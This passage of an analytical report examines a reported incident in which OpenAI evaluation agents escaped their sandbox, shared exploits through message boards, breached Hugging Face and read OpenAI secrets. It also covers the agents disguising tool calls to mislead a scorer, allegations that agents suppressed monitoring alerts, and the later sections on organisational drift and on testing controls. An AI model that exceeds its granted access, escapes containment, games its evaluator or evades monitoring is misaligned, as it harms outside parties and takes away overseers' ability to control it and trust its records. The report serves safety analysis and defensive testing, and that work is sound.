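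None of OpenAI's controls is known to have ended the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July for reasons that METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The disclosure could have prompted OpenAI to search its evaluation records for activity involving Hugging Face. It was less obviously relevant than the earlier warnings, but OpenAI already knew that its agents had recently compromised an internal service.

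The alert that led to containment came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over a machine that ran the package service, and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store. An automatic halt at the first alert might have prevented both.

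OpenAI dates the initial containment to 20 July, although its event log shows responders stopping runs on the 19th. On the 20th, OpenAI removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. It also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which led it to connect the two incidents.

OpenAI then made much broader changes than it had on 5 July. It blocked ExploitGym completely, removed the package service from the research environment, and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, at first with no outbound network access. OpenAI gives no indication that these measures were technically impossible two weeks earlier, but they would have interrupted research that depended on the package service.

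### Common-cause failure

A shared dependency can be worse than a weak layer. Suppose two layers each fail to stop 10% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, 1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1) get past both.

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both layers at once. That shared cause operates in 2% of attempts, and each layer also fails for its own reasons in another 8%. The chance that both fail is then approximately

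0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264, or about 2.6%.

Adding more layers with the same weakness barely improves the result.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

The last column can't fall below 2% however many layers an organisation adds. With two layers that each fail 10% of the time, halving the shared part from a fifth of failures to a tenth would lower the figure to about 1.8%, which in this example is a larger reduction than adding two layers would achieve.

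At OpenAI, the package service was the main shared dependency. The service let agents exchange messages, which broke the isolation between runs, and it forwarded their requests past the network boundary. A flaw in the service also upgraded the shared credential, so the credential no longer limited the agents' authority. An agent could therefore defeat all three controls through one program, even though they look separate in a diagram.

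Even the software that agents were supposed to attack came through the service. OpenAI reported that an agent replaced a stored copy of a test target with a version the agent controlled, but it found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement.

Until 6 July, the shared credential was itself a common cause of failure. Many workloads used it, so agents in all of them could use a flaw that upgraded it. A shared credential also makes it harder to tell from a service's records which run took an action. Removing it was sensible, but agents still shared the service, and most of the damage came afterwards.

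The service also let later runs benefit from an earlier run's success. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found key material and code that earlier agents had left there and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents wouldn't have been enough to prevent this while the files remained.

Monitoring wasn't fully independent either. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to disable the tool. But in its November lawsuit, California cited OpenAI's early October disclosure that internally deployed agents were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

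The agents' records may also be less reliable than they appear. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which an agent had made one tool call look like another. All the cases were small tests, and they were directed at misleading the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different copy of the records, but neither organization resolves the difference.

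METR acknowledges that its own investigation had a similar weakness. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of them. METR noticed no deliberate deception but can't rule it out.

### What the numbers leave out

Nobody measured a 10% failure rate for OpenAI's sandbox, and nobody could have measured how often it would fail because of flaws that were still unknown. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by watching many similar pumps, but a sandbox's year of holding against weaker models is little evidence that it will hold against a new model.

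The agents' attempts were also not independent. The agent that OpenAI's network limits blocked on 9 July then turned to the package service. When one agent found a usable credential or flaw, the message board let hundreds of others use it without repeating the search. Treating each agent as a separate trial would therefore greatly underestimate how far a single discovery could spread.

The calculation is useful for finding weaknesses but can't be used to certify that a system is safe. For each pair of layers, a reviewer can ask which account, service or mistaken belief could defeat both. OpenAI now argues that each security objective needs several overlapping and independent controls. Its new design puts one network barrier at the sandbox and another at the surrounding cluster of machines. It also isolates, restricts or replaces the services that agents can still reach. The two barriers could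 still share an administrator account or configuration source, and OpenAI's report doesn't give enough detail to rule this out.

### Would OpenAI's product safeguards have prevented it?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without many of the protections in OpenAI's commercial products. After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production harness (the program that runs the agent's loop) and system prompt. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI says Codex's harness and system prompt reduced it to less than 1% of the baseline, and calls those experiments preliminary.

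A large effect is plausible because safety instructions sharply reduced some models' forbidden calls in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments. But OpenAI doesn't publish the baseline rate, the number of runs or the separate effects of the harness and the prompt. It's also unclear from "can drop" whether the figure is typical or the best result.

At this scale, even a hundredfold reduction may leave too many attempts. Suppose that without the production safeguards, 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would compromise outside infrastructure. A hundredfold reduction would leave 10, and if those 10 could post what they found on a shared message board, other agents could use it.

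OpenAI's second claim is about auto-review, an optional Codex feature in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Blocking a few early actions might have prevented the later ones that depended on them.

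But a test on recorded actions can't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal. The agents in this incident had spent days researching how to mislead an automated scorer, so they might have done the same with a reviewer. OpenAI also doesn't report how often auto-review flagged harmless actions, and a reviewer that objected to most of an agent's work would be of little use.

The product classifiers are an even less useful comparison. OpenAI writes that they would have flagged the high-risk responses in ExploitGym as unsafe, which is unsurprising because the evaluation asks for working exploits. OpenAI had switched the classifiers off because they would have blocked the assigned work, though they might also have stopped the attack.

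OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But the responders on 27 June had an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

METR's investigation did not verify any of these claims. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the agreed scope. METR thinks it likely that the classifiers would have blocked many of the attack's actions, but it didn't test this. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but didn't specify whether these comparisons were among them. The claims are therefore best treated as OpenAI's early results about its own products.

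OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI didn't pay for the work and that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A reader quoted in a forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticised OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

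### Poor isolation or an unforeseeable attack?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's account of it, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

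Several facts in OpenAI's report support the view that the isolation was poor. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential by design, and that credential was enough to create the first message board. Parts of the package service were readable without logging in. A machine that ran the service had a publicly known kernel flaw. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding rather than research runs. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways that its researchers considered important.

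There is also a substantial case that the agents' capabilities were unexpected. The agents discovered several flaws in the package service that its maker didn't know about, so patching promptly couldn't have closed them. They also divided the work among hundreds of agents and passed on what they learned. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Infobae reports that Altman recalled a message from a security team member who had never seen anything like it. One of the outside investigators published a personal essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

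The two explanations are compatible, and how much each one explains changes over time. OpenAI could reasonably have been surprised in May that agents would invent a message board, because it had no precedent. It had less reason to be surprised after a team saw forbidden internet access later that month, and very little after 5 July, when it knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. An unexpected capability may explain the first escape, but not why tens of thousands of agents were again connected to one service two days after that discovery.

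The threat was partly foreseeable even in May. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, so anyone running it with the classifiers off has reason to assume that a capable agent could attack the software around it. OpenAI could have limited the effect of any flaw, without predicting which one an agent would find, by giving each run a separate, disposable package service with no route to the internet. That would have cost more and made packages harder to supply, but it would have prevented one compromised copy from connecting every run.

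Safety layers can fail together because they share an outdated threat model, even if they run on separate software. If the people who design the sandbox, the credentials and the alert procedures all assume that agents will work separately and give up when they meet an obstacle, agents that work together and persist can defeat all three.

Mowshowitz thinks both explanations leave out something important. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. He also objects that its report includes almost none of the models' verbatim reasoning and none of the employees' reasoning. Without the employees' reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the staff on call on 27 June lacked information, lacked authority to stop the run or underestimated the danger.

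Research that appeared in October supports his wider point that better isolation wouldn't address everything. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, describes how Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors analysed the evaluation's scoring. An agent that couldn't solve a task received the same failing result whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. Better isolation would have limited the damage but left that incentive in place.

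OpenAI's environment continued to have problems after the company announced stronger security. The lawsuit alleges that on 20 September an agent left its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the allegation, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

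The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the higher figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The figure is also hard to interpret without a definition of lost control or the total number of runs. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the lawsuit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also reported incidents.

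If the account of 20 September is accurate, detection was much faster than in July. But stopping the run still depended on people, and two hours is longer than the attack's decisive first step took on 11 July. According to OpenAI's event log, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 that morning, and other agents had the company's production credentials by 05:04.

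## Why do organisations let the gap persist?

Many of the weaknesses described so far, such as the open network in Anthropic's evaluations, were easy to fix, so technical difficulty can't fully explain why such gaps last for months. Four explanations, all older than AI agents, come from research on industry, spaceflight and public institutions.

### Distance and drift

Hollnagel (2017), in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, distinguishes how people assume work should happen (work as imagined) from how it does happen (work as done). He traces the idea to French ergonomists of the 1950s. People notice and adjust when their own day doesn't go as planned, but when they plan other people's work, at another time and place, they get little feedback, and much of it is late or out of date. The retailer's security team, for example, might think two days is a reasonable wait for a database token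 because nobody has told them that auditors want files the same evening.

Hollnagel's article makes a general argument that isn't based on a particular case. It also doesn't explain why a manager who learned of the gap would leave it in place.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why practice tends to move in an unsafe direction. He pictures daily work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push the work away from economic failure, and workers look for easier ways to do it. Together these pressures push the work towards the safety boundary. A safety campaign can counter them, but only for as long as it continues.

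One of Rasmussen's main cases is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. His map of the causes includes added equipment, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, time pressure and a changed docking procedure. People in different parts of the business had each tried to save money or time, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

Several layers of protection can make this drift harder to notice. If one person breaches one layer, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. A shortcut's safety therefore depends on the shortcuts other people have taken. An engineer who broadens an always-allow rule may not know that a colleague has given the same tool a token that can change every table.

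Rasmussen also observed that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law. With AI agents, an organisation can approach the safety boundary without changing its practice, as AISI did when it kept allowing open internet access while models became more capable.

### Accepted warnings and formal compliance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber-like O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. According to a presidential commission, managers had broken internal rules under pressure to launch on time. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial alleged violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules.

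Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews. She concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

She called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found O-ring damage, studied it, tried a remedy and formally accepted the remaining risk. When the shuttle returned safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repeated fixes, such as a heat-resistant putty, seemed to work. The standard could therefore slip a long way without anyone deciding to lower it.

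Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many rules and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the rules are effective. Using an accepted technique makes an organisation look responsible and helps it avoid claims of negligence. If the rules obstruct the work, managers can keep them on paper and let staff work differently, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers then have a reason to avoid close inspection, because it would document the difference between the rules and what staff do.

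Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that avoid information about cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. A company that uses agents might similarly report how many have a policy gate but not what the gates have blocked. The paper is theoretical and relies on earlier research and short illustrations. It does not treat decoupling as fraud, since people may sincerely trust their colleagues to do their jobs properly.

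### Where the predictions differ

None of these authors wrote about agents, so the predictions below are applications of their ideas.

| Explanation | Exceptions to a control | Ignored alerts | Paper compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work as imagined | Begin on the first day, because the rule doesn't fit the work | The procedure assumes that responders have time and authority they lack | Managers sincerely believe the documents |
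| Drift | Increase when deadlines or costs press, and decrease when they ease | Responders are too busy to investigate | The documents stay the same while practice changes |
| Normalisation of deviance | Become easier to approve after each one that causes no harm | Responders investigate and classify the problem as acceptable | The records are honest, but the standard in them has slipped |
| Decoupling | Managers tolerate them while the formal rule remains | The organisation installs an alarm but gives nobody the job of acting on it | Reports count policies and controls instead of results |

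The explanations also call for different remedies. Showing managers how the work is done should help if they only misunderstand it, but will help much less if they benefit from not knowing. Extra staff and longer deadlines should slow drift, but they won't correct a standard that everyone now considers normal. An audit that looks for broken rules could miss normalisation, because people may have followed the rules throughout.

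One failure can involve several of these processes. Staff may make the first exception to meet a deadline, and a month without incidents may then make it seem normal. After OpenAI's June alert, staff identified the cause but let the run continue. This resembles normalisation more than a lack of time to investigate, although the staff's reasoning isn't public.

### Evidence from people who use AI at work

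For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks, and all had used language models. Seven were analysts, nine were engineers, three tested defences by attacking them, and six were managers or security chiefs.

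The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants suggested uses for language models, drew an ideal workflow, rated five risks and proposed safeguards. The researchers recorded whether participants had experienced what they described or only anticipated it.

Participants recommended several safeguards that they rarely used. Almost every participant mentioned retrieval-augmented generation (looking up relevant documents and adding them to the prompt), but only one reported using it. Participants also proposed fine-tuning (training a model further on specialised data), but none had done it. Almost all agreed that running models on their own premises would easily reduce the risk of data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services. One security chief said that employees forwarded data to private email accounts to enter it into ChatGPT.

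The safeguards in use included human review of the model's output and separate servers for each customer. The separate servers already existed, so the language-model tools could use them at little extra cost, but fine-tuning required data, money or expertise that participants said they lacked. This pattern fits Rasmussen's account of cost pressure, and so does many participants' view that competition left them little choice but to adopt language models.

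The study is weaker evidence about controls on agents. Retrieval and fine-tuning mainly make answers more accurate, and neither limits what an agent can do. Many participants also proposed safeguards for an ideal workflow that didn't exist yet, so they couldn't have deployed them. The contrast between advice and practice on cloud services is more convincing because it concerns systems in use, although a centre might send only harmless data to the cloud. All the evidence is self-reported, and most participants were in Western Europe.

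One manager said normalisation might happen when people start to trust the model, skip a review because that is easier, and then "skip it again and again". Thurner and colleagues classified this as an anticipated problem, not an observed one, but a few participants admitted that they didn't always verify the model's output.

*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 201 developers, makes it unlikely that developers approve agent actions carelessly because they don't know the danger. In the survey, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. But among those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

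The survey also included 65 developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than the other developers did. Perhaps they relied on later tests to catch mistakes. That could be reasonable for a code change, which someone can examine before release, but not for a command that deletes data immediately. A survey taken at one time can't show whether these habits came from pressure or from a run of harmless approvals.

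Anthropic's figures on how often users start Claude Code in bypass mode are closer to direct evidence of people turning off a control. They don't show why users did so or whether a container still protected the machine.

Some informal practice strengthens protection. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI assistants, several participants restricted their agents' permissions without formal guidance from their organisations. One had been alarmed to realise that an agent could run scripts on his computer. The pressure to save effort does not, by itself, easily explain why these developers were more cautious than their employers required.

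Decoupling is the least tested of the four explanations. None of these studies compared what companies tell customers or auditors about their controls with what the controls prevent.

### Why exceptions look cheap

Hollnagel calls the choice between finishing quickly and checking carefully the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Choosing speed usually turns out well, so people have good reason to keep doing it.

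An invented calculation shows why experience may not correct them. Suppose that waiting for a narrow credential costs a team $1,000 in delay, and that using a broad one carries a 1 in 500 chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $4,000, so each exception is a bad bargain for the company. But the team notices the delay every time and the loss almost never. If the risks are independent, the chance that 100 exceptions cause no loss is

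0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If the chance of a loss were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $200 and the exception would be worth making. The chance of making 100 exceptions without a loss would then be about 99%. A team that has made 100 exceptions without a loss therefore has very little evidence about whether its policy is sensible or reckless. For the same reason, a series of safe shuttle flights is weak evidence that O-ring damage is acceptable.

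The person who grants an exception may not bear the loss either. In the retailer's case, the engineer saves two days, but a leak would harm the customers. The PocketOS deletion also harmed the car-rental companies that used its software. A security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked who would be responsible for a model's mistake: the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor. If an organisation hasn't answered that question, each of them has less reason to prevent such mistakes.

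Incentives can also make rules too strict. A security team that would be blamed for a leak, but not for a missed deadline, has little reason to keep its reviews short. A company could correct both problems by making one named person responsible for each exception and measuring how long the approved route takes. In his slides on the trade-off, Hollnagel (2017) recommends that tools add no unnecessary delay, which would give people fewer reasons to avoid them.

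### When a workaround is the better choice

Breaking a rule is sometimes the most sensible thing to do. Rasmussen points out that civil servants can strike by following every rule. He also cites research on nuclear power stations, where operators repeatedly modify their instructions, and argues that these violations can be quite rational given the workload and the time available. Instruction writers often consider one task in isolation, while an operator may have several under way.

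Controls on agents can be badly designed. Yu and colleagues found a telephone-company rule that would have blocked nearly all legitimate payment requests. Enforcing it would have made the service worse, and an employee who found another way to take those payments would have been helping customers, so the number of violations is a poor measure of safety.

Hollnagel advises managers to treat the difference between plan and practice as information about the work, and to keep variation within acceptable limits. He advises against forcing practice to match the plan or simply rewriting the plan to match practice. This is useful advice, but managers still have to decide which workarounds are acceptable.

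A good first question is what harm the rule was meant to prevent and what prevents it now. Someone who turns off Codex's sandbox inside a well-isolated container can point to the container and test it. The retailer's engineer can't name anything that would stop the export script from sending out the whole customer table.

Managers also need to know whether other protections have changed, since two shortcuts that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. They should be stricter about exceptions if the action is irreversible or outsiders would bear the loss. An end date helps because it forces someone to reconsider the exception.

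Being open about a workaround is valuable but doesn't make it safe. NASA's engineers documented the O-ring damage and formally accepted it. A reviewer should therefore compare each new exception with the original requirement, not just with the last exception. The reviewer also needs more evidence than the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far.

Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near them. He argued that this may be safer than demanding a wide margin that people gradually erode. For an agent, this could mean showing what a credential can do at the moment someone attaches it to a tool.

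### Judging decisions after a failure

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Rasmussen writes that because people often depart from written instructions, investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule before an accident. Hollnagel warns against explanations of the form "if only they had done X", which can sound convincing without explaining why X seemed unnecessary at the time.

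Vaughan made this mistake when she first accepted the commission's account of rule violations. She corrected it by examining what NASA's staff knew and which rules applied when they made each decision. Someone investigating an agent incident can do the same by looking at similar decisions that ended well. If responders dismissed an alert after 500 identical ones had proved harmless, their decision may have been reasonable, and the better remedy is a more accurate alarm. But if they carried on after confirming that an agent had taken over an internal service, the investigator can criticise that decision without relying on hindsight.

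The theories of drift and normalisation are themselves open to this bias, because researchers developed them largely from disasters. Researchers give much less attention to organisations that take the same shortcuts without an accident. Vaughan reduced the problem by also examining the decisions before successful launches, but she still chose an organisation that she knew had failed. These theories can explain how a gap persists, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is to lead to serious harm.

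Rasmussen adds that removing the immediate cause of an accident may achieve little, because another ordinary mistake could have caused the same accident later. If the retailer dismissed the engineer who added the export script, the next engineer would still face a two-day wait for a safe token.

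## How can anyone tell whether a provision works?

The retailer with the export script needs evidence that its controls would stop a leak. Such evidence comes in four grades. Suppose the claim is that the support agent can't send customer data to an unapproved site.

| Grade of evidence | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The manual describes a network filter | The filter may be off, or may cover only some tools |
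| Configuration | The settings file shows that the filter is on | The filter may have failed to start, or someone may have misunderstood the setting |
| Test | The filter blocks a harmless upload to an unapproved address | Other routes, other kinds of request and later changes |
| Operating records | The filter has blocked a planted test upload every day, with an alert each time | Actions that reach neither the filter nor the log, and attacks unlike the tests |

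Documentation and settings files can be wrong about what is in place. Anthropic's prompts gave false information about internet access, and Claude Code's settings file can show a sandbox that never started. Test scores can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues' policy gate scored perfectly on a test that covered only the kinds of request its rules described.

Operating records are much more useful if they include attempts known to be forbidden. If a gate's log contains no blocked calls, the agent may have attempted nothing improper, or improper calls may no longer reach the gate. If staff plant one harmless forbidden action every day, a missing block or alert means that something has broken.

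The lower grades still matter because a test result applies only to the configuration tested. A tester who doesn't record the settings and software versions can't establish later which configuration passed.

### A programme of harmless tests

The retailer could test its own controls in four steps, using only systems that it owns.

1. **List every path to a serious consequence.** It is better to start from the harm than from the list of tools. For a leak of customer data, the paths include the twelve reviewed tools, the export script, any shell, every site on the network allowlist, every credential the agent can read, and any program that runs files the agent has written. A register of tools helps, but the database's login records may reveal a tool that nobody registered.
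2. **Attempt a harmless forbidden action on each path.** A tester could send an invented customer record to an unapproved address that the retailer owns, delete a dummy table, or request an excessive refund on a test account.
3. **Confirm the block and the alert.** The tester checks whether the record arrived or the table still exists, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. The tester also measures how long the alert took to reach someone who could stop the agent.
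4. **Repeat the tests after every change of tool, model or setting.**

The second step can easily give a false pass. If the tester asks the agent to make the upload and the model refuses, the filter is never tested. The tester should also send the call directly, through the same program and with the same credentials. A misspelt address can also make the upload fail, so the tester should check that the same attempt succeeds in a copy of the system with the filter off. A permitted upload should work with the filter on, since a filter that blocked everything would pass every other test.

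It's also worth stopping the gate itself in the test copy. If calls then go through unchecked, the gate depends on never crashing.

Retesting matters most when a developer changes a control in response to a failed test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own external testers had confirmed the final version. The UK's AISI couldn't properly test that version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

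Testing each control separately can miss an attack that combines weaknesses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US government testers first thought that two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, then found that they could be exploited in combination with an attack on the agent itself. An organisation with a lot to lose therefore also needs skilled people to look for attacks that those tests don't cover.

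Trying three forbidden actions on each of six paths takes 18 attempts, and a script can repeat them after each change. Compiling the inventory takes more work, because somebody has to ask every team what it has connected.

### A scale for comparing sandboxes

Before testing a sandbox, a buyer may want to know what it is supposed to limit. In March 2026 a developer writing as georgebuilds published *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each separately. The developer did this because people use "sandboxed" for things as different as a container and a read-only folder.

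Each layer receives a strength score from 0 to 4.

| Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The limit is cooperative, so the agent's process can ignore it |
| 2 | Software enforces the limit |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and the process can't undo it |
| 4 | The limit is structural, because the thing an agent might attack isn't there |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can adjust the control. An on/off switch scores 1, an allowlist scores 2 and separate policies for each resource score 3. The taxonomy also lists which platforms a product runs on.

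For example, an agent might run in a small virtual machine with an open internet connection and a database password in its environment settings. The operator has instructed it in the prompt not to delete records. georgebuilds calls a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials the most common arrangement, but gives no count. The strength scores below are illustrative, though those for the first three layers and for credentials match the ones georgebuilds gave E2B, a hosted sandbox of similar design.

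| Layer | Question | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | 4 | The agent has its own virtual machine |
| 2. Resource limits | Can it exhaust the processor, memory or disk? | 4 | The virtual machine has fixed amounts of each |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | What can it read, write or delete? | 4 | The virtual machine contains none of the host's folders |
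| 4. Network boundary | What can it contact? | 0 | It can contact any site |
| 5. Credential management | Can it see or leak secrets? | 1 | It can read the database password |
| 6. Action governance | Can it perform destructive operations? | 1 | Only the prompt forbids them |
| 7. Observability and audit | Can anyone see what it did? | 1 | The log is inside the virtual machine, where the agent can change it |

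The average is 2.1, which suggests moderate protection throughout, but the agent could send the whole database to a stranger. The taxonomy avoids this mistake by linking each threat to particular layers. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The example scores below 2 on two of them.

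An external firewall that supplies the password, as Vercel recommends, could fix both if it allowed only approved sites. The sixth layer would stay at 1 because the agent could still delete records.

Strength scores rate the kind of mechanism, not whether it is set up correctly, so a kernel rule that permits access to the wrong folder still scores 3. The scores also depend on which settings the scorer assumes. For example, georgebuilds gives Claude Code a 3 for compute isolation, which can apply only when its optional sandbox is running.

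TechRadar reports that the scorers inferred nearly all the published product scores from documentation, the lowest grade of evidence. However, the project includes a probe that users can run against a real sandbox to check the claims. georgebuilds labels the first version as pending community review.

No score covers what happens after containment fails, such as whether anything stops the agent or replaces stolen credentials. The seventh layer measures the quality of the records, not how quickly an alert reaches a person. OpenAI could have had a high observability score and still decided, as it did in June, to let a run continue after an alert.

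The taxonomy's rule for combining products is also too generous. It takes the higher score at each layer, on the assumption that both products cover the same actions. Suppose one product restricts the shell with a strength of 3 and another restricts MCP servers with a strength of 1. The combined score is 3, but an agent can avoid the stronger restriction by using an MCP server. Scoring each path separately and reporting the lowest score would be safer. Even then, two products that share an administrator account could fail together.

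### What 300 clean trials establish

A test programme produces counts, and a perfect count is easy to overrate. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts at forbidden actions and the gate blocks them all. If the gate's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If a gate passes all 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A gate that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials only about 5% of the time, and a worse gate would do so even less often. When a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound.

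If a provision gets through 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be zero, but the trials can't rule out a rate of 1%. At 10,000 comparable actions a day, that rate would mean 100 failures a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 comparable actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 295 |
| 300 | 1% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
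| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

"Comparable" means that each action is one the gate should block. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and only 10 are forbidden, the 1% bound allows about one failure every ten days. That rate may be acceptable if a failure duplicates an email, but not if it deletes a customer database.

The trials also have to be independent. A gate with fixed rules returns the same result each time it receives the same request under the same conditions, so repeating a request adds almost no information. If the 300 trials consist of 20 kinds of request, each sent 15 times, there are only 20 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 14%. That bound also assumes the tester chose the 20 kinds at random from those that occur in practice, but most testers choose the ones they can think of.

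Adaptive behaviour weakens the inference further, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random either. Suppose one kind of forbidden request in 1,000 gets past the gate. A random sample of 300 would miss it about 74% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Agents that share their discoveries, as OpenAI's did, can exploit a gap in the same way without an outside attacker.

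The system may also change during testing. With 10 planted tests a day, the retailer would collect 300 in a month. If it changed a tool or the model every week, only about 70 tests would apply to each version, which gives a bound of about 4%. It could reasonably pool results across versions for a fixed spending limit, since a new model doesn't alter the rule, but not for a classifier that had changed. A new model may also find a route that the old one never tried, and the old results can't rule that out.

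Sometimes even the count depends on judgement. METR's (2026) measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that evaluations of whole systems, or of several agents together, have more sources of variation than evaluations of a single model.

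Counting the attempts that get past a control is most useful for showing that the control is bad. A single unexpected bypass in 300 attempts proves that a gap exists, and the team can look for its cause. When no attempt succeeds, the list of paths tested matters more than the percentage.

### What outsiders can check

Customers and the public rarely see a company's test results or logs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic survey of what developers disclose, and covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). They found documented sandboxing or virtual machine isolation for 9 agents and third-party testing for 3. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results.

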